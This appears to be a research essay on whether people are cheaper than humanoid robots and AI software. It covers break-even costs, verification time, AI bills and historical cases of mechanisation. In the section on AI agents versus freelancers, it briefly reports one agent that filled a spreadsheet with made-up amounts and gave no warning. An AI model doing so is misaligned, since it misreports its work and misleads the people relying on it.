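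JPMorgan estimates that a robot costs $10 to $12 an hour. If two robots do the work of one person, replacing an hour of human work costs $20 to $24. That is less than the $30.50 an hour that Agility gives for a worker, but close to Sankar's range for ordinary warehouse staff. Minevich cites reports of more than $35 an hour from early industrial deployments, where robots work few hours and people watch them closely. The highest estimate is Rojas's, at about $51 an hour for a leased Digit working one 40-hour shift.

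The research company IDTechEx expects humanoid robots to cost less than $5 an hour by around 2030, but only at industrial sites that keep them very busy, according to EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output*. It also cautions that an hour of robot time is not directly equivalent to an hour of human labour. Comparing Roland Berger's $2 an hour with a worker's $30 means comparing the running cost of a robot in 2035 with the full cost of a person in 2026.

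Huxiu found no project whose owners had published everything a buyer would need: the price, the hours of acceptable work, the stoppages, the human interventions and the money saved. Until somebody does, every figure for the full cost of humanoid work rests partly on assumptions.

### Machines built for one task

Firms can use other machines, as well as people, instead of humanoids. According to the consultancy Roland Berger, simple tasks such as carrying boxes between storage areas and picking parts from shelves are the natural first uses for humanoids, but wheeled vehicles and camera-guided arms can already do many of them. It thinks firms often try humanoids on such tasks to learn about the technology, not because the robots save money. Early orders are therefore weak evidence that humanoids are worth buying for the work they do now.

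The blog Live in the Future puts the human cost per tote at $0.80 to $0.90 when labour is scarce and workers earn $22 an hour with overtime. The humanoid robot Digit begins to look competitive with that, but never with the Autopicker, Brightpick's tote-handling machine. The human figure implies that a person moves only about 25 to 40 totes an hour, which seems slow. If people are faster, Digit compares worse with them, but the ranking of the two machines stays the same.

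Humanoids need to offer something that specialised machines don't, and their makers point to flexibility. Suppose a factory has 1,500 hours a year of loading parts into a machine and 1,500 hours of moving boxes. A Digit breaks even at about 2,620 hours, so neither task alone would justify one, but the two together would. The robot could do one task on each shift, and the factory wouldn't have to rebuild its aisles. Roland Berger sees this as the distinctive advantage of humanoids, if one robot can do several tasks reliably without fresh preparation for each. The Shenzhen engineers needed half a year to prepare their robots for a single task.

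Cheaper humanoid robots change little for workers where a specialised machine already does the task for less than a person. They threaten the remaining work, which is too varied or too small in quantity to justify a specialised machine. A humanoid would have to do several of these small tasks to break even, so it needs to be more versatile than any one of them requires.

### What cheaper robots would change

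The best argument against people staying cheaper is that robot prices will fall. The parts for Agility's first commercial Digit robots cost about $150,000 per robot. Agility expects that to drop to $75,000 when it builds 1,000 robots a year and to $30,000 at 10,000 a year. To get from the first target to the second, each doubling of yearly output would have to cut the cost by about a quarter. IDTechEx expects the average selling price of humanoid robots to fall from about $114,700 in 2024 to around $37,000 by 2030.

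Agility's own plan may not reach the volume needed for the lowest figure. It projects about 800 Digit v5 robots at work in 2027, 7,000 in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035. Growing from 7,000 to 25,000 in five years, while replacing the original 7,000 as they wear out, would mean building an average of 5,000 robots a year. Leasing also means Agility has to pay for the robots before customers do. At the launch cost, hardware for the first 1,000 robots would total $150 million. In 2025, the company had sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million.

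But Agility doesn't have to bring costs down alone, because makers of motors, sensors and batteries can sell to all the robot companies. Chinese firms built about 15,000 humanoids in 2025, against about 500 in North America, by Roland Berger's count. In November 2026 JPMorgan forecast that American production would reach 300,000 to 400,000 humanoids by 2030 (Gunn, 2026, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*), at least 600 times the North American figure for 2025. If that happens, suppliers will have more than enough volume to make parts more cheaply. However, Roland Berger finds that American restrictions on Chinese parts can double or triple the cost of critical components.

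Suppose the price to the customer falls to $50,000, a quarter of what Agility charges now, and everything else stays the same:

| Robot | Yearly cost | Break-even at human speed | Break-even at half human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit at $200,000 | $80,000 | 2,620 hours | 5,250 hours |
| Robot at $50,000 | $50,000 | 1,640 hours | 3,280 hours |
| Robot at $50,000, with 10 per cent interest | $54,500 | 1,790 hours | 3,570 hours |
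| Robot at $50,000, with $15,000 a year for software and maintenance | $29,000 | 950 hours | 1,900 hours |

A robot that works as fast as a person becomes worth buying at $50,000 even if it runs only one shift, so thousands of smaller workplaces could consider one. A half-speed robot at that price still needs about 63 hours of work a week to break even. Cutting the price by three quarters lowers the break-even hours by only a little more than a third, because the deployment fee and the yearly charge stay the same. Even a free robot working at human speed would need about 1,310 hours of work a year to cover them.

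Further savings would have to come largely from software and maintenance. Agility charges $36,000 a year for these but estimates that servicing a robot costs it only about $15,000, so competition could lower the charge substantially. A $50,000 robot with yearly costs of $15,000 would have to work 950 hours a year at human speed to match the cost of human labour. At half human speed it would need 1,900 hours, which one ordinary shift would just cover.

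## What AI software costs compared with office work

A firm that gives office work to AI software has no robot to buy. It still pays to set the software up, to run the computers and to have people check the results. The cost of each acceptable result is

*F*/*N* + *C* + *v* × *w*,

where *F* is the yearly cost of setting up and maintaining the system, *N* is the number of acceptable results a year, *C* is the cost of computing for each of them, including failed attempts, *v* is the hours people spend checking and correcting each one, and *w* is the fully loaded labour cost per hour. A person who takes *h* hours to produce the same result costs *h* × *w*. For a camera system that inspected products in 2023, most of the cost was *F*. For a programmer's AI agent in 2026, *C* can be the largest item, and for a good deal of office work the comparison turns on *v*.

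### Why small and scattered tasks stayed with people

Until a few years ago, a firm that wanted a computer to look for scratches on a product usually had to pay engineers to build a system for that one task. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated how often such systems were worth building in American businesses at 2023 computing prices. For each of 414 tasks that computer vision could do, they compared the five-year cost of a system that was accurate enough with the cost of the workers' time.

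About 36 per cent of jobs included at least one of the 414 tasks, but only 8 per cent included one that was worth automating. The work worth automating accounted for 23 per cent of the wages that firms paid for these tasks, or 0.4 per cent of all wages.

In the study's example, a bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each. Checking the ingredients takes up about 6 per cent of a baker's work, so a camera that spotted bad ones could save at most about $14,000 a year. The study's standard project costs $1,765,000 to build and about $243,000 a year to maintain. Spread over five years at the study's 5 per cent interest rate, the total is about $631,000 a year, excluding data and computing. The bakery would need about 220 bakers to break even.

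The bakery might not save even the $14,000. Taking 6 per cent of the work from each of five bakers frees less than a third of one job, and the owner gains only if she can cut somebody's hours or sell more bread. A baker who is already in the room needs only a few seconds to check the raspberries for mould, while the camera system costs the same whether it serves five bakers or five hundred.

Svanberg and colleagues also considered a bare-bones version with free data, free computing and a small engineering team. It would cost $165,000 to build and about $123,000 a year to maintain, so a bakery would need about 55 bakers to break even. With costs this low for every task, the share of wages worth automating rose only from 23 to 49 per cent, because many of the tasks are small parts of jobs in small firms.

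Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, by members of the same team, estimates that a firm with 5,000 employees could automate less than a tenth of its vision work at a profit, and that even a firm with more than a million workers would lose money automating the last 15 per cent. Automation spreads slowly as systems get cheaper, because each further share of the work consists of smaller tasks, and costs have to fall by a large multiple before automating them is profitable.

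### What general-purpose models changed

The Brookings article also gives the estimate that has held up best. If suppliers sold vision systems to whole industries at competitive prices, automation would be worthwhile for tasks that account for up to 88 per cent of the wages paid for vision work. General-purpose AI models spread the cost further, because one model serves many industries and kinds of task. The baker can photograph the raspberries with her phone and ask a chatbot about them without hiring an engineer.

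Employees can therefore start using AI before their firm has set anything up. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites a survey in which 45 per cent of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs by the second quarter of 2026. In October, 24 per cent of American businesses with employees reported using AI. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one large firm can employ as many people as hundreds of small ones, but the gap is what one would expect of a tool that employees can use without a company project.

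Firms still face set-up costs. A firm that wants AI to plan how to keep a large customer has some of the relevant facts in its sales database, but its account managers know the rest and may never have written it down. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) studied a million exchanges between businesses' programs and Claude from August 2025. Tasks with longer answers needed disproportionately more background information. They estimate that a task with ten times as much input produced only about 2.4 times as much output. They suggest that collecting scattered information may hold firms back more than the models' abilities do. For such a firm, *F* is now mostly the cost of putting its own records in order.

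### Partial and full automation

Svanberg and colleagues considered only systems good enough to replace the person at a task. Li and colleagues, an overlapping team, also allowed for partial automation, which accounts for most of the saving in their estimate of 11 per cent. They concluded that, because near-perfect accuracy is expensive, partial automation is often cheapest in the long run as well as during a transition.

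But the study's results for shared systems suggest that the cheapest arrangement depends heavily on who pays for a more accurate system. Suppose a firm's clerks spend $200,000 worth of time a year copying invoice details into a database. A system that handles 80 per cent of the invoices costs $20,000 a year, one that handles 95 per cent costs $60,000, and one that handles 99.5 per cent costs $300,000, with clerks doing the rest. The table gives each firm's yearly cost for systems and clerks together.

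| Invoices the system handles | One firm pays for the system | Ten similar firms share it | A hundred firms share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 80% | $60,000 | $42,000 | $40,200 |
| 95% | $70,000 | $16,000 | $10,600 |
| 99.5% | $301,000 | $31,000 | $4,000 |

A firm with a system to itself should automate 80 per cent of its clerks' work. If ten firms share a system, they should automate 95 per cent, and if a hundred share it, the clerks have almost nothing left to do. Li and colleagues also find that wider sharing leads firms to use better systems and automate more. An office that uses a general-purpose model shares it with millions of other customers.

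The table's figures also depend on the system flagging the invoices it will get wrong and passing those to a clerk. If it can't flag them, someone has to check every invoice.

### When computing costs a dollar or two

In 2025, AI agents cost far less than freelancers for some office tasks. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 freelancers with several AI agents on 16 tasks, such as analysing attendance data and designing a logo. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. One agent program cost $0.94 per task with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. On tasks that both people and agents completed, the agents took 88 per cent less time.

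The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower than the freelancers'. One agent could not read some scanned bills, so it filled the spreadsheet with made-up amounts and gave no warning. The agents' cost figures also exclude human oversight, which Wang and colleagues think may still be necessary.

As a rough calculation, suppose an agent costs $2.39 per attempt and succeeds on half of the tasks, and a freelancer redoes the other half. The average cost per task is then $14.79, which cuts the saving from 90 per cent to 40 per cent. The firm also has to check which tasks need redoing. If checking costs more than about $10 per task, or 40 per cent of the freelancer's price, AI becomes the more expensive choice.

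### When the AI bill is larger than the payroll

In April 2026, Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) published the remark, and many other outlets repeated it as evidence that people are cheaper than AI.

Catanzaro's team spends more on computing than on payroll, but this is weak evidence that people are cheaper than AI. As om.co's *With AI, Headline isn't the story* (2026) points out, a large computing bill is natural for a team that does research on advanced AI models. The computers are research equipment, not a substitute for the staff. The investor Tunguz estimates in *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer* (2026) that Anthropic spends 2.3 times its payroll on compute. This is also weak evidence, because Anthropic uses that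 compute to train its models and serve its customers.

Other examples are closer to ordinary office work. *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools by April, after using leaderboards to encourage engineers to adopt them. That shows that Uber planned badly, but not that the tools cost more than its engineers. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) recounts that a Stockholm software engineer told The New York Times he probably spent more than his salary on Claude, and that some heavy users ran up more than $150,000 in a month. Tech Brew's *AI is so expensive that humans look cheap again* (2026) mentions a monthly Anthropic bill of $113,000. Over a year, that would pay for about six senior engineers at $224,000 each, the full cost Tunguz uses.

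Such bills are rare. Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, has data on more than 70,000 American firms. In June 2026, the top 1 per cent of firms by AI spending paid $7,500 per employee per month, while the median firm paid $11.38, according to Dina (2026), in *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*. Huxiu's *Ramp AI Index显示最积极采用AI的公司每月每位员工花费7500美元* (2026) adds that the top tenth paid about $611, and that an American software engineer earns about $16,000 a month on average. Even among the heaviest spenders, the average bill per employee was less than half of an engineer's pay, though the bills for some employees must have been well above that average.

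At the low end of this range, an employee who costs $40 an hour has to save 17 minutes a month to cover the monthly price of $11.38. At the high end, an engineer who costs $224,000 a year has to produce about 40 per cent more to cover $7,500 a month.

### Why cheap tasks can add up to a large bill

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is on average a little shorter than a word, so a firm's bill is the price per token multiplied by the number it uses. Huxiu reports that by June 2026 the price of computing at the level of GPT-4 had fallen 98 per cent since late 2022, while firms' total AI bills had risen by about 320 per cent. If firms had bought only this cheaper computing, they would be using about 210 times as many tokens. The true increase is probably smaller, because many firms switched to newer and more expensive models.

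Longer tasks are one reason for the growth. At each step, an agent usually has to process the record of everything it has done so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to that record, the agent processes 55,000 tokens over ten steps, which costs 17 cents at $3 per million tokens. A hundred steps take about 5 million tokens and cost $15, and a thousand steps take about 500 million and cost about $1,500. Real bills grow more slowly because suppliers usually charge less for text that the model has just processed, and an agent can replace old records with a summary. But the cost of a person's work rises roughly in line with the hours, so AI's cost advantage can shrink as tasks get longer.

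Huxiu's figures for single interactions show a similar pattern. A simple exchange cost about $0.04 in 2023, while one with a well-organised system of agents cost about $1.20 in 2026, thirty times as much, although each token was much cheaper.

Failed attempts also use tokens, so an agent that succeeds one time in three costs three times as much per success as it does per run.

Firms also use AI for work that nobody did before. At Ramp, more than 800 employees put over 1,500 small applications on an internal platform within six weeks, according to Huxiu. Ramp probably wouldn't have paid programmers to write most of them. The AI bill for such work should be compared with what the applications are worth, not with a wage, because the alternative was not to do the work. Most firms still can't measure that worth.

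Svanberg and colleagues found that only 23 per cent of wages for vision tasks were worth automating, because engineers and data cost too much. Computing in their model cost about 40 cents for each hour of human work it replaced, so the study does not support executives' complaints about computing bills, although Rogelberg cites it for that purpose. Since then, general-purpose models have reduced engineering costs, and agents have raised computing costs. Firms' spending on AI has shifted from capital towards operating costs, which makes it easier to try AI on a small task but harder to predict the cost of a large one.

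### What computing is likely to cost next

Although the price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen, the spending-management firm Tropic found in December 2025 that fees for AI software had risen by 20 to 37 per cent in a year, according to Rogelberg. In April 2026, Anthropic did not have enough servers to meet demand, and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages (Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026)). When computing capacity is scarce, its price also depends on what other customers would pay for it.

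Some early users of AI software paid less than it cost to run their work. GitHub, Microsoft's platform for programmers, admitted that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same, and that it had absorbed much of the extra cost. It then moved to charging by usage, as Where's Your Ed At's *AI's Economics Don't Make Sense* describes. A firm that tested an agent under a flat subscription may therefore pay far more for the same agent under usage-based pricing.

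The consultancy Gartner forecast in spring 2026 that the cost of running a very large language model would fall by more than 90 per cent over the next four years, or about 44 per cent a year. A firm that now spends $7,500 per employee each month would then pay $750 for the same work. Recent experience suggests that the firm would also use AI for more work. Charles Phillips, co-founder of the private equity firm Recognize, told Semafor that costs per unit were falling while total costs rose, and that companies disliked the unpredictability. In October 2026, two consultancies were still warning of rising AI costs, according to *AI costs are rising for organizations, reports warn* (Capelouto, 2026).

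### When free computing still costs too much

Esposito and Zhang state the condition for using AI on a task that takes a person one hour. A firm uses AI if *C* + *v* × *w* is no more than *w*, so computing, retries and human checking together must cost no more than the hour of labour. If the firm also has to pay for installing the system, its savings over time must cover that separately. The most a firm can spend on computing is therefore (1 − *v*) × *w*. For an employee who costs $60 an hour, the limits are:

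| Checking and correcting, per hour of work replaced | Most the computing can cost |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | $54 |
| 30 minutes | $30 |
| 54 minutes | $6 |
| 60 minutes or more | Nothing: a person is at least as cheap even if computing is free |

Suppose a paralegal, whose time costs $60 an hour, takes an hour to read a long lease and summarise its unusual clauses. An AI model can write a summary in seconds for free, but a summary that leaves out a clause can look complete, so the paralegal still has to read the lease. Reading it takes 45 minutes, comparing it with the summary takes 10, and corrections take another 10 on average. The AI route therefore takes 65 minutes and costs $65, which is $5 more than doing the work by hand.

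The comparison should count only the checking that AI adds. If a paralegal takes 60 minutes to write a summary and a senior colleague always spends 20 minutes checking it, the work takes 80 minutes. If the paralegal instead spends 65 minutes on an AI summary, and this replaces the senior colleague's check, the work takes 15 minutes less. The checker's pay also matters. A lawyer who costs $120 an hour has to check the AI summary in under half an hour for the check to cost less than an hour of a paralegal's work at $60.

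When checking the AI's work takes almost as long as doing the task, a small cut in checking time can help as much as a large cut in the price of computing. Suppose a task takes a worker an hour and costs the firm $60. If checking the AI's work takes 54 minutes at the same wage, the firm can spend up to $6 on computing before AI costs more than the worker. Cutting the checking to 48 minutes raises that limit to $12, so the firm can use AI on tasks that need twice as much computing. Halving the price of computing has the same effect.

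Checking takes longer for some tasks than for others. A programmer can run tests on code, and an accountant can see whether a column adds up to the bank balance. A person who asks for every relevant court case has no such test, because finding a missing case means repeating the search. One check can also cover several steps, as in the chains of tasks that Demirer and colleagues studied, which spreads the checking time over more work.

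Wang and colleagues let their freelancers use any tools they liked, which provides some evidence on checking. Those who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3 per cent faster than those who used none. Those who handed AI the whole task worked 17.7 per cent slower, partly because of the time they spent checking and debugging. In Esposito and Zhang's terms, their *v* was about 1.2, so they would have lost time even if computing were free. But only about a quarter of the 48 recorded sessions involved AI, and freelancers handed over the whole task in only a quarter of those, so the slowdown rests on about three people. Those people may also have been less skilled to begin with, as Wang and colleagues note. The result shows that *v* can exceed 1 but gives little indication of how often it does.

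### Why checking keeps some automation partial

Checking also changes the invoice example. Suppose a hundred firms share the system that handles 99.5 per cent of invoices, but it doesn't flag its mistakes. A clerk has to check every invoice, which takes half as long as typing it in. Each firm then spends $100,000 a year on checking, which raises its total cost from $4,000 to $104,000. The firm still saves 48 per cent, but it needs half its clerks' hours to check for mistakes that occur in only one invoice in 200.

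Firms that share an AI system still have to check their own invoices, so sharing doesn't spread the cost of checking. That cost is a better reason to expect partial automation to last than the cost of making the system accurate, which a large supplier can divide among its customers.

A firm can get rid of the cost of checking AI output by checking less of it. If a check costs $20 of someone's time and 2 per cent of the results contain a serious mistake, a check that catches every mistake is worth doing only when a mistake costs more than $1,000. A firm might reasonably skip it for a meeting note and keep it for a tax return. It can also check a sample, as factories do, provided the mistakes are not concentrated in a few unusual cases that the sample is likely to miss. The threshold rises as models become more accurate. At a 0.2 per cent error rate, the same check is worth doing only when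 a mistake costs more than $10,000. Better models can therefore remove human hours from a task quite suddenly, when a firm decides that it no longer needs to check the results.

### Whether firms respond to the price

Appel and colleagues asked whether businesses avoid using Claude for tasks that cost more to run. At first sight, businesses used it more for those tasks. Computing and mathematical tasks cost over 50 per cent more than sales tasks, yet made up 44 per cent of the exchanges. Across broad groups of occupations, a 1 per cent higher cost went with about 3 per cent more use.

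When the researchers compared more similar tasks, the relationship between cost and use reversed but stayed weak. A task that cost 1 per cent more had 0.29 per cent less use. They conclude that what a model can do and how much the result is worth matter more to businesses than the price of computing.

Esposito and Zhang's condition would predict this for cheap tasks. If an employee costs $60 an hour and checking takes half an hour, the firm can spend up to $30 on computing, so doubling the computing cost from $1 to $2 doesn't affect whether it automates the task.

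The data compare different tasks within one month, so they can't show how firms would respond if prices changed. They also cover only businesses that were already paying for Claude, so tasks that were too expensive to give to AI don't appear. Each record is one request and one answer, so a long job may count many times, which could make expensive kinds of work look more popular than they are. The cost covers only computing, not the hours people spent on checking.

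The 0.29 figure also does not explain why firms' bills have risen. If it described how firms respond to prices, a 10 per cent price cut would raise use by about 3 per cent and cut spending by about 7 per cent. Spending rose as prices fell, so better models and new uses must account for much of the growth.

In August 2025 most firms were spending very little on AI software, so they had little reason to watch its price. Some of the heaviest users have since begun to watch it. Microsoft is cancelling most of its direct licences for Anthropic's coding tool and moving its engineers to its own tool, according to Rogelberg, and Uber is rethinking its AI budget.

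## How the level of wages decides which machines are used

A robot that costs $80,000 a year is worth using for 3,000 hours of work if workers cost $30.50 an hour, but not if they cost $20. Wages differ between countries, and they change as employers bring in machines. A machine that costs more than workers in one place can therefore cost less than workers in another, or in the same place a few years later.

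### Zeira's condition for using a machine

*Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) models inventions that save labour but need more capital. In the simplest version, a firm uses a machine only if its annualised capital cost is no higher than the wages it saves. This is the robot calculation without the running costs. Firms in a high-wage country therefore adopt machines that firms in a low-wage country don't, even if both know how to build them.

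Machines also affect the wage. Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, workers earn $10 an hour, and somebody invents a machine that does one task for $5 per hour of labour replaced. The table uses the wage formula in Nakamura and Zeira (2018), *Automation and Unemployment*, and assumes that displaced workers find other jobs, that the interest rate stays the same, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 2. The poor country produces 40 per cent as much from the same inputs.

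| Machines on offer | Wage in the rich country | Labour share in the rich country | Wage in the poor country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | 100% | $4.00 |
| One at $5 | $11.25 | 80% | $4.00 |
| A second at $10.50 | $11.35 | 70% | $4.00 |

The first machine makes one task cheaper, so the economy produces more and an hour spent on the other nine tasks is worth more. This raises the wage from $10 to $11.25, which makes the second machine worth using. Higher wages encourage firms to use machines, and the machines raise wages further. In the poor country, even the first machine costs more than the worker, so the wage stays the same. The rich country's wage therefore goes from 2.5 to 2.8 times the poor country's. Zeira's second main result is that adoption widens the gap between countries in this way.

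One problem with the 1998 model, Nakamura and Zeira point out, is that the labour share eventually falls to zero. In their version, new tasks for people keep appearing. Firms go on adopting machines only while wages are high, and wages stay high only if new tasks appear faster than machines take over old ones. They conclude that unemployment caused by automation shrinks towards zero over time. However, they assume that labour keeps a positive share of income, so the model isn't evidence that it will.

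### The spinning jenny in England and France

The best-known test of Zeira's condition involves the spinning jenny, which the Lancashire weaver James Hargreaves built in the mid-1760s. It let one woman spin many threads at once. A jenny with 24 spindles cost about 70 shillings, while a spinning wheel rarely cost more than one shilling.

Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, calculated what a spinner would have gained by buying a spinning jenny. In his central case, she spins for the equivalent of 100 full days a year and the jenny triples her output per hour, so she makes the same yarn in about 67 fewer days. An English spinner earned 6¼ pence a day in the late 1780s, so those days were worth about 35 shillings. After 7 shillings for maintenance, she gained 28 shillings a year on a machine that lasted ten years, a return of 38 per cent a year. A French spinner earned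 9 sous a day and the jenny cost 140 livres (2,800 sous), so her return was only 2.5 per cent. Other investments at the time paid about 15 per cent.

A spinning jenny cost about 134 days' full-time pay in England and 311 in France. Allen estimates a return of −5.2 per cent in India, but this is much less certain because he had to guess the price there.

By 1788 Britain reportedly had 20,070 spinning jennies. France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in factories with state support. The gap was not due to French ignorance of the machine, since the government's inspector of foreign manufactures had obtained a jenny from Lancashire in 1771 and officials had tried to popularise it.

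Other historians dispute the wages in this calculation. In *Spinning the industrial revolution*, Humphries and Schneider (2018) collected records of hand spinners' earnings and found no sign of a high-wage economy in spinning. Allen replied in *Spinning their Wheels* that they couldn't establish an hourly wage because they didn't know how many hours the women worked. Humphries and Schneider answered in *Losing the Thread* that many of the recorded wages were for full days or weeks of work. They also added more than 1,500 observations, which again showed that spinners earned little even compared with other working women. Merchants paid spinners by the pound of yarn, and in Suffolk they met once a year to agree on the rate. Neither daily wages nor these rates rose in a way that could explain why the jenny appeared when it did.

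Allen's result for England holds even if he overestimated wages by a fairly large amount. With his other figures unchanged, the return on the jenny falls to 15 per cent only if the daily wage was about 3¾ pence, 40 per cent lower than he assumed. The objection about timing is harder to answer, but it mainly concerns why somebody invented the jenny, and less why English spinners bought it.

Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, raised a more damaging objection. Allen assumed that a spinner with a jenny would make the same amount of yarn in less time. If she worked as long as before and sold three times as much yarn at the old rate, Allen's own figures would give a French return of over 50 per cent, and the jenny would have been profitable in both countries. Allen answered that spinners probably worked only until they reached a certain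 level of consumption. Humphries and Schneider find this hard to reconcile with the spinners' poverty.

The old rate would have fallen if thousands of women had tripled their output, so the French return was probably between 2.5 and 50 per cent. The jenny was a better investment in England under either assumption, as Zeira's condition predicts. Whether it was a bad investment in France depends on how much yarn French spinners could have sold and at what price, and nobody has good evidence about that.

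### What American growers did when they lost their workers

The end of the bracero programme, which brought seasonal Mexican workers to American farms, is a cleaner test because a change in the law caused it. The US government closed the programme at the end of 1964, excluding almost half a million workers, in the hope of improving pay and employment for American farm workers.

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states by how much they had relied on braceros before the programme ended. If a smaller workforce raised pay, farm wages should have risen most in the states that had relied on braceros most. The economists found no detectable effect on wages or employment, and could rule out the wage rise that theory predicts when growers keep the same technology and crops. Growers had instead adopted methods and switched to crops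 that needed less labour.

Growers mechanised without a rise in wages, but this is consistent with Zeira because their decision depends on the wage they would have to pay without the machine. Suppose, with invented figures, that braceros cost $1 an hour, that a machine does the same work for $1.20 per hour replaced, and that only $2 an hour would attract enough Americans. Without braceros, growers buy the machine and nobody pays the $2. Recorded wages hardly change, because growers will not pay more for labour than the machine costs.

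A shortage of workers therefore raises pay only up to the cost of the best substitute. Growers had good substitutes, including other crops. A hotel that lost its cleaners in 2026 could not buy a machine that makes beds reliably, so it would have to raise wages or close rooms.

### Why Britain went back to washing cars by hand

When labour becomes cheaper, people can also return to a task that machines had taken over. Britain had almost no roadside hand car washes in 2004 and an estimated 10,000 by 2013. Garage owners said the number of car-washing machines had more than halved in 15 years, according to ERPEC News Live's *Eastern Europeans clean up in the UK*. The machines still worked, but customers could get a cheap wash by hand.

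Part of the reason was unlawful pay. One person interviewed by the New Statesman (2015) said that counting the cars and washers at a car wash for a few hours would show that the business couldn't be paying the minimum wage. Suppose three people take ten minutes to wash a car. That half-hour of labour would cost £3.35 at the legal minimum of £6.70 an hour in late 2015, but only £2 at £4 an hour. If a machine wash cost the garage £3, the machine would be cheaper than lawful labour but more expensive than labour at £4 an hour.

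A study by the University of Nottingham's Rights Lab and the office of the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner found that most hand car wash workers are subject to some form of labour exploitation, such as excessively long hours and exceptionally low pay (Anscombe, 2018). The GLAA, the British agency that investigates labour abuse, reports in *Industry profile car washes* (2020) that exploited workers in the trade are unlikely to receive the minimum wage and that their exploiters commonly house them.

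Unpaid tax also helped the hand washes. A garage that charges £5 and pays value added tax at 20 per cent keeps £4.17, while a cash business that doesn't declare the sale keeps £5. Disused petrol stations probably helped too, by providing ready-made sites, as did some drivers' preference for a wash by hand. The complaint about lost machines came from the garages' trade association, which had an interest in blaming its members' competitors. Nobody has measured how much of the change each cause explains.

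The Conversation's *The return of the hand car wash and the UK's productivity puzzle* describes hand car washes as part of a "low-wage, low-productivity trap". Under Zeira's condition, labour this cheap gives owners no reason to buy a machine that would let each worker wash more cars. Without the machine, each worker's output stays too low to support higher pay.

### Ageing workforces and industrial robots

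An ageing population can also make workers scarce. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, argue that ageing leads to more industrial robots because it creates a shortage of middle-aged people who do manual production work. In American data, robots mostly replaced workers aged 36 to 55. Countries where the number of older workers rose faster relative to middle-aged ones adopted more robots, and American local labour markets that aged faster had more robot-related activity.

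They also predicted that the response would be strongest in industries that rely heavily on middle-aged workers and in those with the most tasks that robots can do. The data supported both predictions. Productivity rose and the labour share fell in the industries that were easier to automate, compared with other industries.

Current figures roughly fit this pattern. In 2025 South Korea had 1,066 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, Singapore 873, Germany 469, Japan 452, the United States 323 and China 193, against a world average of 152, according to Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026). South Korea, Germany and Japan all have ageing workforces and high wages, but they also have large car and electronics industries, which buy the most robots. The ranking alone can't separate these causes, so Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparisons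 are more informative.

Robot density figures also depend on how well each country counts its factory workers. The International Federation of Robotics ranked China third in the world in *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024). Less than two years later, it ranked China 22nd in *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* because it had switched to newer official employment data. China still had more robots than any other country, and its density has risen by 147 per cent since 2020, the fastest growth of any large economy in the 2025 figures.

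### When "people are cheaper" means that wages have fallen

People can stay cheaper than machines because their pay has dropped. Suppose a warehouse with 3,000 hours of work a year buys a Digit robot because people cost $30.50 an hour. The workers it displaces then offer to work at a full cost of $26 an hour. This raises the robot's break-even point from about 2,620 hours a year to 3,080, so the next warehouse of the same size hires people. A cost comparison there will correctly show that people are cheaper than robots, even though workers now earn 15 per cent less for each hour.

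The same thing can happen repeatedly as machines improve. If the cost of a machine falls from $30 per hour of labour replaced to $20 and then to $10, people can keep the task by accepting $29, then $19, then $9. Economists sometimes call this a stabilising force, because automation lowers wages relative to the cost of machines and so discourages further automation. It stabilises employment, but it does so by lowering workers' wages.

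Machines may have lowered English spinners' pay, making hand spinning more competitive. Allen reports that spinners had earned 8 to 10 pence a day before their pay fell to 6¼ pence in the late 1780s. The lower figure is for women spinning wool, and he suggests that machines had begun to spread in wool, or that cotton spinners who had lost their work to machines had moved into it. On his other assumptions, a spinning jenny would have returned about 61 per cent a year at a wage of 9 pence, compared with 38 per cent at 6¼ pence. Lower pay made the spinning wheel more competitive, but not by enough to prevent its replacement.

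Robots have put similar pressure on pay in modern factories. *From immigrants to robots*, a study of American industries between 1996 and 2016, estimates that adding one robot lowered an industry's employment and wages by about as much as adding two to three workers would have. There were still too few robots in those years to have much effect on wages overall.

Displaced workers don't always have to accept lower pay. In the example with ten tasks, their wages rose because the other nine tasks became more valuable. A warehouse worker who can earn $30 elsewhere won't stay for $26. Her pay falls only if the other jobs open to her are worse, perhaps because they require a different skill or are in another city, or because many displaced people want them at the same time.

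Comparisons of the cost of people and machines should show how pay has changed over time. If people are cheaper than a machine while their pay is rising, the machine isn't good enough yet or there is too little work to justify its cost. If their pay has been falling along with the machine's price, they are competing with the machine, and automation has made them cheaper to hire.

### What stops wages from falling

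A minimum wage doesn't guarantee a job, because it can make people more expensive than machines. Suppose displaced workers would accept $10 an hour and the minimum wage is $15. If a machine costs $18 for each hour of labour it replaces, firms hire people and pay them between $15 and $18. If the machine costs $12, firms use it, although without the minimum wage they would have hired people for $12 or less. How well those people do depends on whether they find better jobs.

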